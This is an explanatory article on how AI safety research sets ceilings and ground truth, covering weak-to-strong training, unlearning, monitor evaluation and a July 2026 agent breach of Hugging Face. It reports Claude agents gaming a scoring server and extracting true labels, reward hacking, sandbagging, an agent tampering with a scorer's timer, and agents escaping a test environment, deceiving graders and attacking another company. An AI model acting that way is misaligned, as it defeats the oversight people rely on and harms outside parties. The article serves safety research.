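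The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent feature to the model.

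Explicit instructions didn't solve the problem. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements with fact-checkers' ratings, the researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that agreed better with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes found by principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. Combining probes this way did not reliably help on other datasets.

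Rare failures were also hard to detect. The Ctrl-Z dataset contains ten-command sequences, some of which download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use that training set, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

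The ceiling itself is doubtful in the most unbalanced case, where every training example is safe. A probe trained on true labels then has only one label to learn from, so it can't learn which direction means "malicious". Canavan and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher AUC, which requires true labels from both classes. They did the same for the unsupervised probes, so the published scores for those probes are somewhat inflated, since a team without labels would have to find the direction some other way.

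Ctrl-Z has another feature that could inflate its ceiling. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the commands in the malicious ones. A supervised probe might learn to recognise the weaker model's commands, which would help it on this dataset but not against real malware.

The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and save high and low scores for the maths. The researchers measured this with

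relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the combined set gives maths and politics equal weight. If the scores for maths and politics have identical distributions, relative confidence is 50%. If the political scores all sit near the average maths score, it approaches 100%. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect maths. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers report that bootstrapped few-shot ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

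The supervised probe did well on this dataset, but its training data, besides giving true labels, identified which claims were opinions and set their target score at 0.5. The gap between the probe and the label-free methods therefore partly reflects information about which questions have answers. A team could supply that information without knowing any of the answers, so part of the gap may be easier to close than it looks.

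The researchers could detect the failures in these tests only because they had kept the true labels. A team using such a method to look for crimes people would miss would have no labels to check it against, and a high share recovered on GSM8K would not have helped them foresee a failure. Canavan and colleagues warn that the method could fail silently until it failed catastrophically.

### Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

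PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so it is a convenient target for automated research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine Claude agents tried to raise it. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Some of the test data came from the same sources as the training data, and some came from new ones.

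Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000.

This is a large improvement, but the people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Humans also helped choose the agents' research directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human result, still well below 0.97.

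The agents' best method carried over to other tasks. Retuned but otherwise unchanged, it had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. Another of their top methods reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied on judgements the strong model made before training, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

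The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full study it had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 apparently hasn't been tested at that scale.

In the method Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried, the untrained strong model first compares the two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. A statistical model then estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to give a probability. The student trains on these probabilities, and its own predictions help to revise them. On the production data, the strong model's initial preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers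 suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help, since they had tried only a simple choice between A and B.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents had no access to the true labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. This was enough for them to find several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without using the weak teacher.
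- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them, because some models' solutions were more often correct.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted true labels from the server. They changed the prediction for one example, left the rest alone and checked whether PGR went up.

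The researchers hadn't predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions worked only at extreme settings, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified hacked entries, so the hacks don't invalidate the results. Disqualification works well against an agent that runs the code to get the answers. It can't fully remove the effect of unlimited scoring, because a method that involves no hacking also scores higher when its developer picks the version that did best on the test. If an agent submits 100 equally good versions of a method, and chance independently shifts each PGR by about 0.04 in either direction, the best version will on average score about 0.10 too high.

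The extracted labels probably mattered less. The agents targeted the five examples they were least sure about, and on a test set of 1,000 examples with a ten-point gap, five corrected answers could add at most 0.05 to PGR. But repeating the method enough times would reveal every label in the set.

Testing on data from a new source isn't enough to catch such shortcuts. On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests, because those tests contained the same patterns. The researchers used chat preferences for the main experiment because they were harder to game. The transfer of the best method to maths and code is better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents hadn't developed the method on those tasks. However, the retuning may have inflated the maths and code results too.

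A hack can even push PGR above one. For example, an agent that runs a program can be almost certain whether it works, while the ceiling model has to judge by reading it. A score near or above one therefore doesn't show that the student learned anything from its weak teacher. Checking that requires inspecting the method or testing it without the teacher's labels.

### A perfect score as the ceiling

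The ceiling in the April study was the score of a model trained on true labels. In an August 2026 study of automated researchers, Anthropic instead measured "safety headroom" up to a perfect score, which no run has shown to be reachable. Figures from the two studies aren't comparable, though both are shares of a gap.

Suppose a method raises a safety score from 60 to 75 out of 100. Relative to a perfect score, it has recovered 15 of the 40 missing points, or 37.5%. But if the best possible training would reach only 80, perhaps because some of the test labels are wrong, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 available points, or 75%. A funder who saw only the lower figure might pay for a second project to recover the other 25 points when only five are available.

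A perfect score is useful as a ceiling because no method can exceed it, whereas another method may beat a model trained on true labels. Reporting that model's score as well shows readers a level that is known to be achievable.

### Students that beat training on true labels

A model trained without true labels can outperform one trained with them even when no cheating is involved. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from a weak teacher's activations, whether the teacher's answer was correct. They kept only the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct and trained larger students on them. On chess puzzles, a student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% after this training, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of puzzles with true labels. The teacher solved 6.9%.

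One reason is that the "true" labels weren't always the best moves. About 5% of the teacher's moves differed from the official solutions, and in those cases a strong chess program often rated the teacher's move higher. Two-thirds of these moves counted as wrong led to a winning checkmate.

However, most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student solved 43.6%. The selected puzzles therefore account for 3.7 points of the improvement, and the teacher's moves for the remaining 0.5. The original ceiling used true labels on ordinary puzzles, and choosing better puzzles would have raised it.

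The selected puzzles were easier than average, which might have helped the students learn. To test this, the researchers trained other students on puzzles of matching difficulty without selecting for correct labels. The easier puzzles helped the smaller students but not the 14-billion-parameter one, which solved 35.9%. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain its result when trained on the selected puzzles.

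The advantage also depended on the models. When the students and teacher came from the OLMo family, the largest student solved 41.5% of the puzzles after training on filtered weak labels and 54.5% after training on true labels. Filtered labels were significantly better than true labels in four of the eight combinations of models and statistically indistinguishable from them in one.

The method also needs true labels to train the network that evaluates the teacher's answers. For chess, these labels came from a separate part of the same puzzle collection. For the multiple-choice questions, they came from a different benchmark, which is closer to the situation of a team with no labels for its own task.

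### Changed preferences and the two parts of the gap

The ceilings so far mostly come from training and testing on similar data. But a safety team often has labels for one set of conversations and needs the model to judge another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested ANCHOR and three other weak-to-strong methods in this situation. ANCHOR trains the student on weak labels but penalises it when its internal activations move far from those of the pretrained model.

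The paper splits the shortfall on new data into two parts. Take three models, all of the same size: one trained on true labels from the new source, one trained on true labels from the old source, and a student trained on weak labels from the old source. Testing all of them on the new source gives

total gap = transfer gap + weak-supervision gap

transfer gap = (true labels, new source) − (true labels, old source)

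weak-supervision gap = (true labels, old source) − (weak labels, old source)

The transfer gap is the performance lost when training labels, even perfect ones, come from different data than the test data. It is the same for every weak-to-strong method, so the methods differ only in the rest of the loss. The table gives averages in percentage points, over 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on new data.

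| Method | Gap on familiar data | Gap on new data | Transfer part | Weak-supervision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| With a confidence term | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

The confidence term encourages the student to make confident predictions instead of copying its teacher's mistakes. In SEAM, the strong model uses stated principles to write reasons for and against each answer, and the weak model then picks the label.

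On average, only ANCHOR beats its ceiling on familiar data, although the other methods sometimes beat theirs on particular datasets. On new data, all four fall about 5 to 8 points short of their ceilings. SEAM does worst there, but it had already failed on familiar data, so changed preferences aren't its main problem.

For ANCHOR, better weak supervision would add only 0.23 points on average if it produced a student as good as one trained on true labels from the old source. Collecting labels from the new source or improving transfer could target the other 5.22 points. These figures aren't strict limits, because a student can sometimes beat the true-label model from its own source, but they suggest that most of the loss comes from the change of source.

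The transfer part may include disagreement about what counts as a good reply. The labels in HelpSteer3 are graded ratings from several human annotators, those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, and those in Anthropic's helpfulness data are simple human choices between two replies. The preferred replies also differ in length, averaging 389 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data. A model that has learned one group's preferences perfectly will still lose points when it is tested on another group's. The researchers can't separate this effect from changes in the prompts or the style of the replies, because the labels, prompts and style all changed together.

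Averages also hide failures on particular pairs of training and test datasets. A Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 0.33 points higher than its weak teacher on HelpSteer3 (a PGR of 0.095) and 4.69 points higher on UltraFeedback, but 2.61 points lower on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The share of the gap that a method recovers therefore applies to only one dataset and one ceiling. Readers also need the scores of the baseline, the student and the ceiling model to judge whether the gap was wide enough to measure. If the method is meant for new data, the most useful addition is the score on that data of a model trained on true labels from the old source. This takes one more test of a model that the researchers have already trained, and without it they can't tell whether a shortfall comes from the weak labels or the change of data.

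## Experiments that give unlearning methods a perfect target

A developer might use unlearning to remove a language model's knowledge of biological weapons, and an investment firm might use it to remove the influence of market data when a licence expires. The surest way to do this is to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted material, but that is very expensive for a large model and requires finding all the unwanted material in an enormous training set. Unlearning methods are meant to get the same result by changing the existing model.

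Unlearning methods aim to reproduce the retrained model, so researchers use it as the oracle. Its behavior is the ground truth for how a model behaves if it never saw the material. Researchers can train such an oracle when the models are small. To test the deletion of particular records, they train it on all the other records. For a capability, it is less clear which data to leave out. Lee and colleagues define their oracle as a model trained on the original data with everything directly related to the capability filtered out, so it may still learn from material that is only indirectly related.

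### The oracle-matching experiment

Methods that try to match the oracle's outputs normally have to approximate them, because nobody has the oracle. Lee and colleagues trained an oracle in each of two settings, so they could see what happens when a method matches its outputs almost exactly.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
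| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of all four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training data | The English only | About 100 million tokens of addition, subtraction and English text |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text |

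The experiment had five steps:

1. Train the original model on everything.
2. Train the oracle without the unwanted material.
3. Train a copy of the original model to match the oracle's outputs. This is the pretrained student.
4. Train a network with random weights to match the same outputs. This is the fresh student.
5. Train both students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, and compare how quickly they pick it up.

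In steps 3 and 4, the students learned to match the probabilities that the oracle gave to every possible next token, on both the wanted and the unwanted material. This kind of training is called distillation. The KL divergence between each student and the oracle fell almost to zero, so all three models gave practically the same outputs.

Step 5 imitates an attacker who tries to bring the capability back. Lee and colleagues repeated it with ten learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and at each point took the best result any of them had reached. These results are compared with the oracle's own progress, because a model that has never seen Korean can still learn it. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in generative models, makes the same kind of comparison after 50 steps of training on 20 forgotten samples.

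The pretrained student regained the unwanted capability much faster than the oracle learned it, in both settings and at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues plot these results as learning curves and don't give a single speed ratio. The attack used 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text that the original model was trained on.

The fresh student learned about as slowly as the oracle, even though both students had copied the same outputs from the same teacher. This rules out the possibility that the oracle's outputs on Korean text had taught the pretrained student something about Korean, or that distillation makes any model quick to retrain. The pretrained student must have learned faster because of the weights it started with, and its weights still held much of what it needed.

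### What a perfectly achieved proxy can refute

The pretrained student's outputs were already about as close to the oracle's as they could get. Matching the oracle's outputs more closely, through a better training objective or more training, will therefore not be enough to stop quick relearning in methods that start from the original weights. This also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet. Lee and colleagues could not have shown this by testing existing methods one at a time, because the next method might have done better.

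The same goes for any proxy that experimenters can achieve almost perfectly. If they still miss the goal, one experiment rules out the whole family of methods that rely on that proxy alone. A good result would have been less decisive, because a real method might never get that close to a perfect match. If the pretrained student had relearned as slowly as the oracle, the experiment would have shown that near-perfect matching was enough in these settings.

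Matching outputs is still useful, since the fresh student had the same outputs as the pretrained student and resisted relearning. The experiment doesn't rule out methods that alter the weights or activations more deeply. It also doesn't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, where knowledge of a dangerous subject may be mixed with useful knowledge far more than Korean is with English.

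The conclusion also depends on measuring relearning speed, because the two students would have looked equally good if judged by their outputs. Relearning speed is the right measure for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain it. A company that keeps its weights private and controls who can fine-tune them may care more about whether a clever prompt can bring the capability out, which this experiment didn't test.

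Bruce Lee, the study's first author, draws a stronger conclusion in a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He suspects that no method can robustly remove a capability from an ordinary trained network with little compute, because the same weights support many behaviours. He thinks a developer must either keep the model from learning the capability or damage the network enough to destroy the structure behind it. Even heavy damage may not be enough, so the developer still has to test for relearning. This is a plausible explanation of the result, but the oracle-matching experiment tested only one way of changing a trained model. Lee also says he has no formal argument for why relearning has to work this way.

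### Replacing the oracle with something real

The fresh student was robustly unlearned, but making it required an oracle, and anyone who has the oracle can use it instead. Lee and colleagues turned the experiment into a practical method by replacing its idealised parts one at a time.

They first replaced the oracle teacher with the original model after ordinary unlearning, which hides a capability with little compute. In the arithmetic setting, they used ten steps of MaxEnt, which makes the model's answers on unwanted material as uncertain as possible. This cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. They then distilled this model into a network with random weights.

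The new network relearned much more slowly than its teacher, the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Copying worked less well when the teacher was worse. After RMU, a method that scrambles the model's activations on unwanted material, the arithmetic teacher got only 62% of the wanted problems right and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones. Its student relearned faster than the students of better teachers, but still more slowly than the teacher.

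Training a network from random weights is expensive, so the researchers next replaced the fresh student with a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call the full method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It sets the student's starting weights to

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student reaches at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks. More damage makes the student more robust but takes longer to repair.

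The researchers measure robustness as the share of the gap recovered between the unlearned model, which is the baseline, and the oracle, which is the ceiling. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computing needed for retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The modest saving on computing fits Lee's view that robust removal can't be done with little computing.

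UNDO worked less well on a more realistic task, removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. It slowed relearning, but with α at 0.25 the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%, and UNDO's overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. With α at 0.6, the value that had worked well in the small settings, MMLU fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

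Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. At that α, the small models needed about 20% to 35% of their original training data to recover, but the researchers had enough computing power to use only 0.015% of Gemma's. A developer with more computing power might do better, but nobody knows yet whether the small-scale result would hold for larger models.

### Closure, and how a method can forget too much

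An unlearning method can also make a model worse than the oracle at predicting the deleted data, because a model that never saw some data may still predict them quite well. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) shows this with models that rank S&P 500 stocks by how volatile they will be over the next five days. In its scenario, a licence for one year of data has expired. Retraining one of these models takes 3 to 18 minutes on a single processor, so Ye could make 3,200 pairs of models, each with one model trained on all the data and an oracle trained without the deleted data.

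In one test, the full model's rankings for 2020, the year of the COVID crash, had a correlation of 0.55 with actual outcomes. The correlation was 0.51 for the oracle, which had never trained on 2020. Most of the full model's skill on that year therefore came from patterns in the other years, and an unlearned model should keep that skill.

Ye measures progress towards the oracle by closure, which is based on each model's prediction error on the deleted data:

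closure = (method's error − full model's error) / (oracle's error − full model's error)

Closure uses the same formula as the share recovered, but a value above one means something different. A share recovered above one means the student did better than expected by beating a model trained on true labels, whereas a closure above one means the method made the model worse at predicting the deleted year than the oracle, which never saw that year. If the full model's error is 0.5 and the oracle's is 0.9, a method that raises the error to 0.7 has a closure of 0.5, and one that raises it to 1.1 has a closure of 1.5. Both miss the target error by 0.2.

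TS-Unlearn is prone to overshooting because it is designed to push predictions for the deleted period towards random noise. It covered at most a fifth of the distance to the oracle at its standard setting, but went past the oracle at more aggressive settings, and the correlation on later test data fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

Another method, the hinge, penalises the model until its error on the deleted data reaches a fixed threshold. Ye set the threshold at 1, roughly the error of a model that predicts the average for every stock. The table gives the hinge's closure for 2020 on the three types of model that forecast better than a simple statistical benchmark. Each range covers four five-year training periods.

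| Type of model | Closure with the hinge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 0.44–0.79 | Stops short |
| TSMixer | 0.74–1.18 | Stays near the oracle |
| Transformer | 1.12–1.36 | Overshoots |

The hinge succeeded with TSMixer partly by luck, because the threshold fell between the full model's error and the oracle's. For calmer years, the oracle's error was below the threshold, so the same setting would overshoot.

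Ye concludes that a team can't rely on any of these methods without checking it against an oracle for the same type of model and training period. The hinge had the smallest worst-case miss for all three types in the table, so a team that knew these results might choose it by default. But the team still couldn't tell whether the hinge had unlearned too little or too much. On a weaker type of model, the hinge overshot about fivefold. Once a team has retrained a model to check the method, it can use that model and skip unlearning.

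How much overshooting matters depends on the purpose. The licence holder wants the model it would have had without the data, so closure above one is an error. A developer removing knowledge of weapons might accept a model that does worse than the oracle on that subject if it stays useful and resists relearning, neither of which closure measures.

The oracle's score can also depend on how the categories are named. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, removed all the training examples of certain kinds of customer request from models that classify messages sent to a bank. In their main tests, the retrained oracle still put 21% to 32% of the deleted examples in the right category, because the category names gave clues. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes and retrained the oracle, it got none right.

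Offering fewer categories also changed the target. In one case, the oracle's accuracy rose from 27% with all the categories to 80% with only 12, most of them chosen at random. One unlearning method's progress towards the oracle then fell from 59% to 32%, although neither model had changed.

### Restoration, suppression and the wrong measure

Closure compares average errors, but two models can have the same average error and make different predictions. Comparing the models' full output probabilities is a stricter test. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made this comparison with nine language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model eight invented facts and tried to remove four of them. The oracle went through the same training without those four facts.

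The experiments compared two approaches. Restoration methods are meant to return the model to its state before it learned the facts, either by matching the earlier model's outputs or by subtracting the weight changes that came from learning them. Suppression methods make the right answers less likely, for instance by running the usual training in reverse. When the models had forgotten similar amounts, restoration left them closer to the oracle, with a KL divergence of about 2 to 4, compared with 5 to 7 for suppression. On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, the divergence was about 0.1 for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression.

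Yang and Yeung measured these distances, which make restoration look clearly better, on the same wordings they had used in training. When they reworded the questions, models that had seemed close enough to the oracle turned out to have retained much of what they should have forgotten. On average, these models' loss on the facts they were meant to forget was 2.82 nats lower than it should have been if they had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

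The restoration method that matches the earlier model's outputs was one of the worst at removing the facts. Rewording the questions was enough to reveal what remained, without any relearning. This supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion with a different method and a weaker attack, but it also weakens the case for restoration methods in general. Methods that edited the weights directly made the model forget the facts across different wordings, but they damaged other knowledge. The evidence for a difference between training on outputs and editing weights therefore seems stronger than the evidence that restoration beats suppression.

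Yang and Yeung also set fixed limits on how much an unlearned model could still know, how much other knowledge it could lose, and how well it could recover after relearning the facts. The oracle itself met all of these limits in only 1 of 45 cases, so the limits were at fault when only 3 of 820 unlearned models met them. Retraining the oracle also gave somewhat different results each time. In a typical model family, one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 nats between retrainings, so smaller differences between a method and the oracle may only reflect this variation.

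Yang and Yeung made a fake unlearned model by lowering the scores of the right answers just before the model produced its output, which left its knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every test based only on outputs, including those with reworded questions. They expect relearning would expose the fake at once, because the model would have almost nothing to learn.

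## Ground truth from labelled transcripts and real incidents

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers built the task themselves and so knew the right answers. A team that monitors AI agents doing real work needs another source of ground truth. It can plant flaws in tasks and record when a model exploits them, pay people to label transcripts of past runs, or reconstruct what happened in an incident.

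| Source of answers | Main cost | Realism | Likely label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted exploits | Building the tasks and getting a model to exploit them | Low, because researchers choose the flaws | Faulty honest work that counts as a hack |
| Reviewed transcripts | Readers' time | High for spontaneous behaviour, lower for behaviour that researchers asked for | Bad behaviour in runs that nobody read closely |
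| Reconstructed incidents | Investigators' time, computing, and access to private records | Complete, but for a single case | Missing or altered records, and disputes about motive |

### Planted exploits

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests the same answers. An answer that passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one probably contains a hack, so labelling takes almost no extra work once the problems exist.

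Getting models to hack was much harder. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried many variations, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The smaller Qwen model in the test-overwriting environment had learned to hack without such a prompt. One likely reason is that a single loophole worked on every problem there, whereas EleutherAI used many different exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another.

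Label errors also produced some of the apparent hacks. When an honest solution contained a bug, a flawed checker with too few tests would pass it and the secure checker would reject it, which made it look like a hack. Many of the "hacks" in one training run were errors of this kind, though later versions of the dataset have fewer.

The researchers then temporarily set reinforcement learning aside and fine-tuned models on examples of exploits. EleutherAI's later work used 1,200 problems and needed about 20,000 generated answers to measure how often one model hacked at various points in training. At the earliest point, the researchers found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. They also tried an estimate that takes less compute, which starts the model off with text that makes hacking likely and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the earliest point,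 this estimate was about 100,000 times too low. When a behaviour is this rare, a team may have to do very many runs to find a few cases for its monitor to catch.

### Transcripts that people have reviewed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun using LLM monitors in its evaluations but had no ground truth to test them on. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems. The dataset covers 403 tasks and 21 models, and 7,179 of the transcripts are public.

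| Contents of MALT | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous reward hacking | 103 |
| Spontaneously giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Spontaneous reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Other spontaneous behaviour, such as hardcoding answers | 34 |
| Prompted behaviour resembling sandbagging | 1,505 |
| Benign, reviewed by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

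The rows add up to slightly more than the total because a transcript can have several labels. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can.

METR found the spontaneous hacks by looking for unusual scores, searching for words like "cheating" and "exploit", and having models help classify transcripts. A person then reviewed every hack before it entered the dataset. The review makes the positive labels fairly trustworthy, but the dataset contains only the kinds of hacking that these methods could find.

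The search found no spontaneous examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce it. The model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging too easy for a monitor to detect. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". A check of 100 edited transcripts found no mistakes. The edits remove an obvious clue, but the model was still sandbagging because it was told to.

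The monitors were language models that gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10. On the reviewed transcripts, the best had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimates that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

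These figures leave 13 points of headroom for detecting reward hacking and 22 for sandbagging, if every label is right and a perfect monitor could catch every case. METR doubts that transcripts always contain enough evidence to make this possible. It also warns that a high score on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for catching real problems, because the dataset has few natural examples and the prompted ones are often obvious.

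### How label error moves the ceiling

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A monitor that judges every transcript correctly will disagree with those labels, so its measured accuracy, and therefore the measured ceiling, will be about 95% instead of 100%. An oracle that reads the labels will still score 100%, so an oracle run can't reveal the errors. A team aiming for 100% could spend a long time trying to close a five-point gap caused entirely by labelling mistakes.

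If a label has two possible values and errors are random, with e the fraction of wrong labels, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

With 5% of labels wrong, a baseline monitor that is truly 60% accurate would score 59%, an improved monitor that is truly 80% accurate would score 77%, and a perfect monitor would score 95%. The headroom shrinks from 40 points to 36. The share recovered is still 0.5, because the improved monitor gains 18 of those 36 points. But if the team assumes a ceiling of 100%, it will calculate the share as 18 / 41, or 0.44, and underrate the monitor.

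The distortion is much worse when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hack and 5% of labels are wrong at random, 95 real hacks and 495 honest runs will be labelled as hacks. A perfect monitor would flag only the 100 real hacks, so it would appear to catch just 95 of 590, or 16%, even though its measured accuracy would be 95%.

METR expects about 6% of MALT's unreviewed transcripts, or roughly 490 runs, to be mislabelled. That is more than four times the number of spontaneous reward hacks in the whole dataset, although the mislabelled runs may contain other behaviours. If all of them contain behaviour a monitor should flag, a perfect monitor would appear to raise false alarms on 6% of the unreviewed runs and fail METR's 5% standard. METR avoids this by reporting monitor results only on the reviewed transcripts. A team with less money for reviewers could have people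 check a random sample of the labels, plus any that a good monitor disagrees with.

Label errors that aren't random can also make a monitor look better than it is. In one MALT transcript, an agent asked to speed up some code tampered with the clock that the scorer used. The monitor gave the run a cheating score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. If a similar model had written the labels, this transcript would have counted as benign and the monitor's verdict as correct. A real monitor's measured performance can therefore be too high even when the measured ceiling is too low.

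### What developers have found in their own runs

OpenAI faced the same problem when it monitored a frontier model during training, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). The model had found two ways to avoid running the tests on its code, and both spread to nearly every training environment. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search, and they used the results as ground truth.

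A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of these hacks, while one that read only the actions caught 60%. Against these labels, the first monitor's precision was 77% and the second's was 81%. But the labels covered only two hacks, so a correct flag on any other hack counted as a false alarm. Baker and colleagues checked by hand and found that many of the apparent false alarms coincided with attempts to exploit flaws in particular problems. Even a perfect monitor would have scored below 100% on precision, and the monitor that read the reasoning may have scored lower than the other partly because it caught more of these unlabelled hacks.

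OpenAI has since moved from training runs to its staff's everyday use of coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the company reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most serious kind. The monitor also flagged every case that employees separately reported. That is encouraging, but cases that employees notice are probably easier to detect than those nobody notices, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many cases the monitor misses.

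Developers can also turn past failures into labelled tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that behaved badly during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. OpenAI says doing better on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that such tests reflect how safely a model behaves in use, but they cover only failures that somebody has already seen.

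### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to test how well its models could attack software. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board and 700 that took part in the attack.

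A perfect detector would have had plenty of evidence. The board held over 70,000 messages and files, and the agents discussed the attack in their reasoning even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI also found that the models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Missing information doesn't seem to have been the main problem here, though it can put a low ceiling on a monitor that reads only reasoning.

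The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how early a detector could have helped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the cyber evaluation, and they advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline |
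| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11 | The breach of Hugging Face begins |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown party |
| July 19 | A further alert prompts the investigation that leads OpenAI to its own agents the next day |

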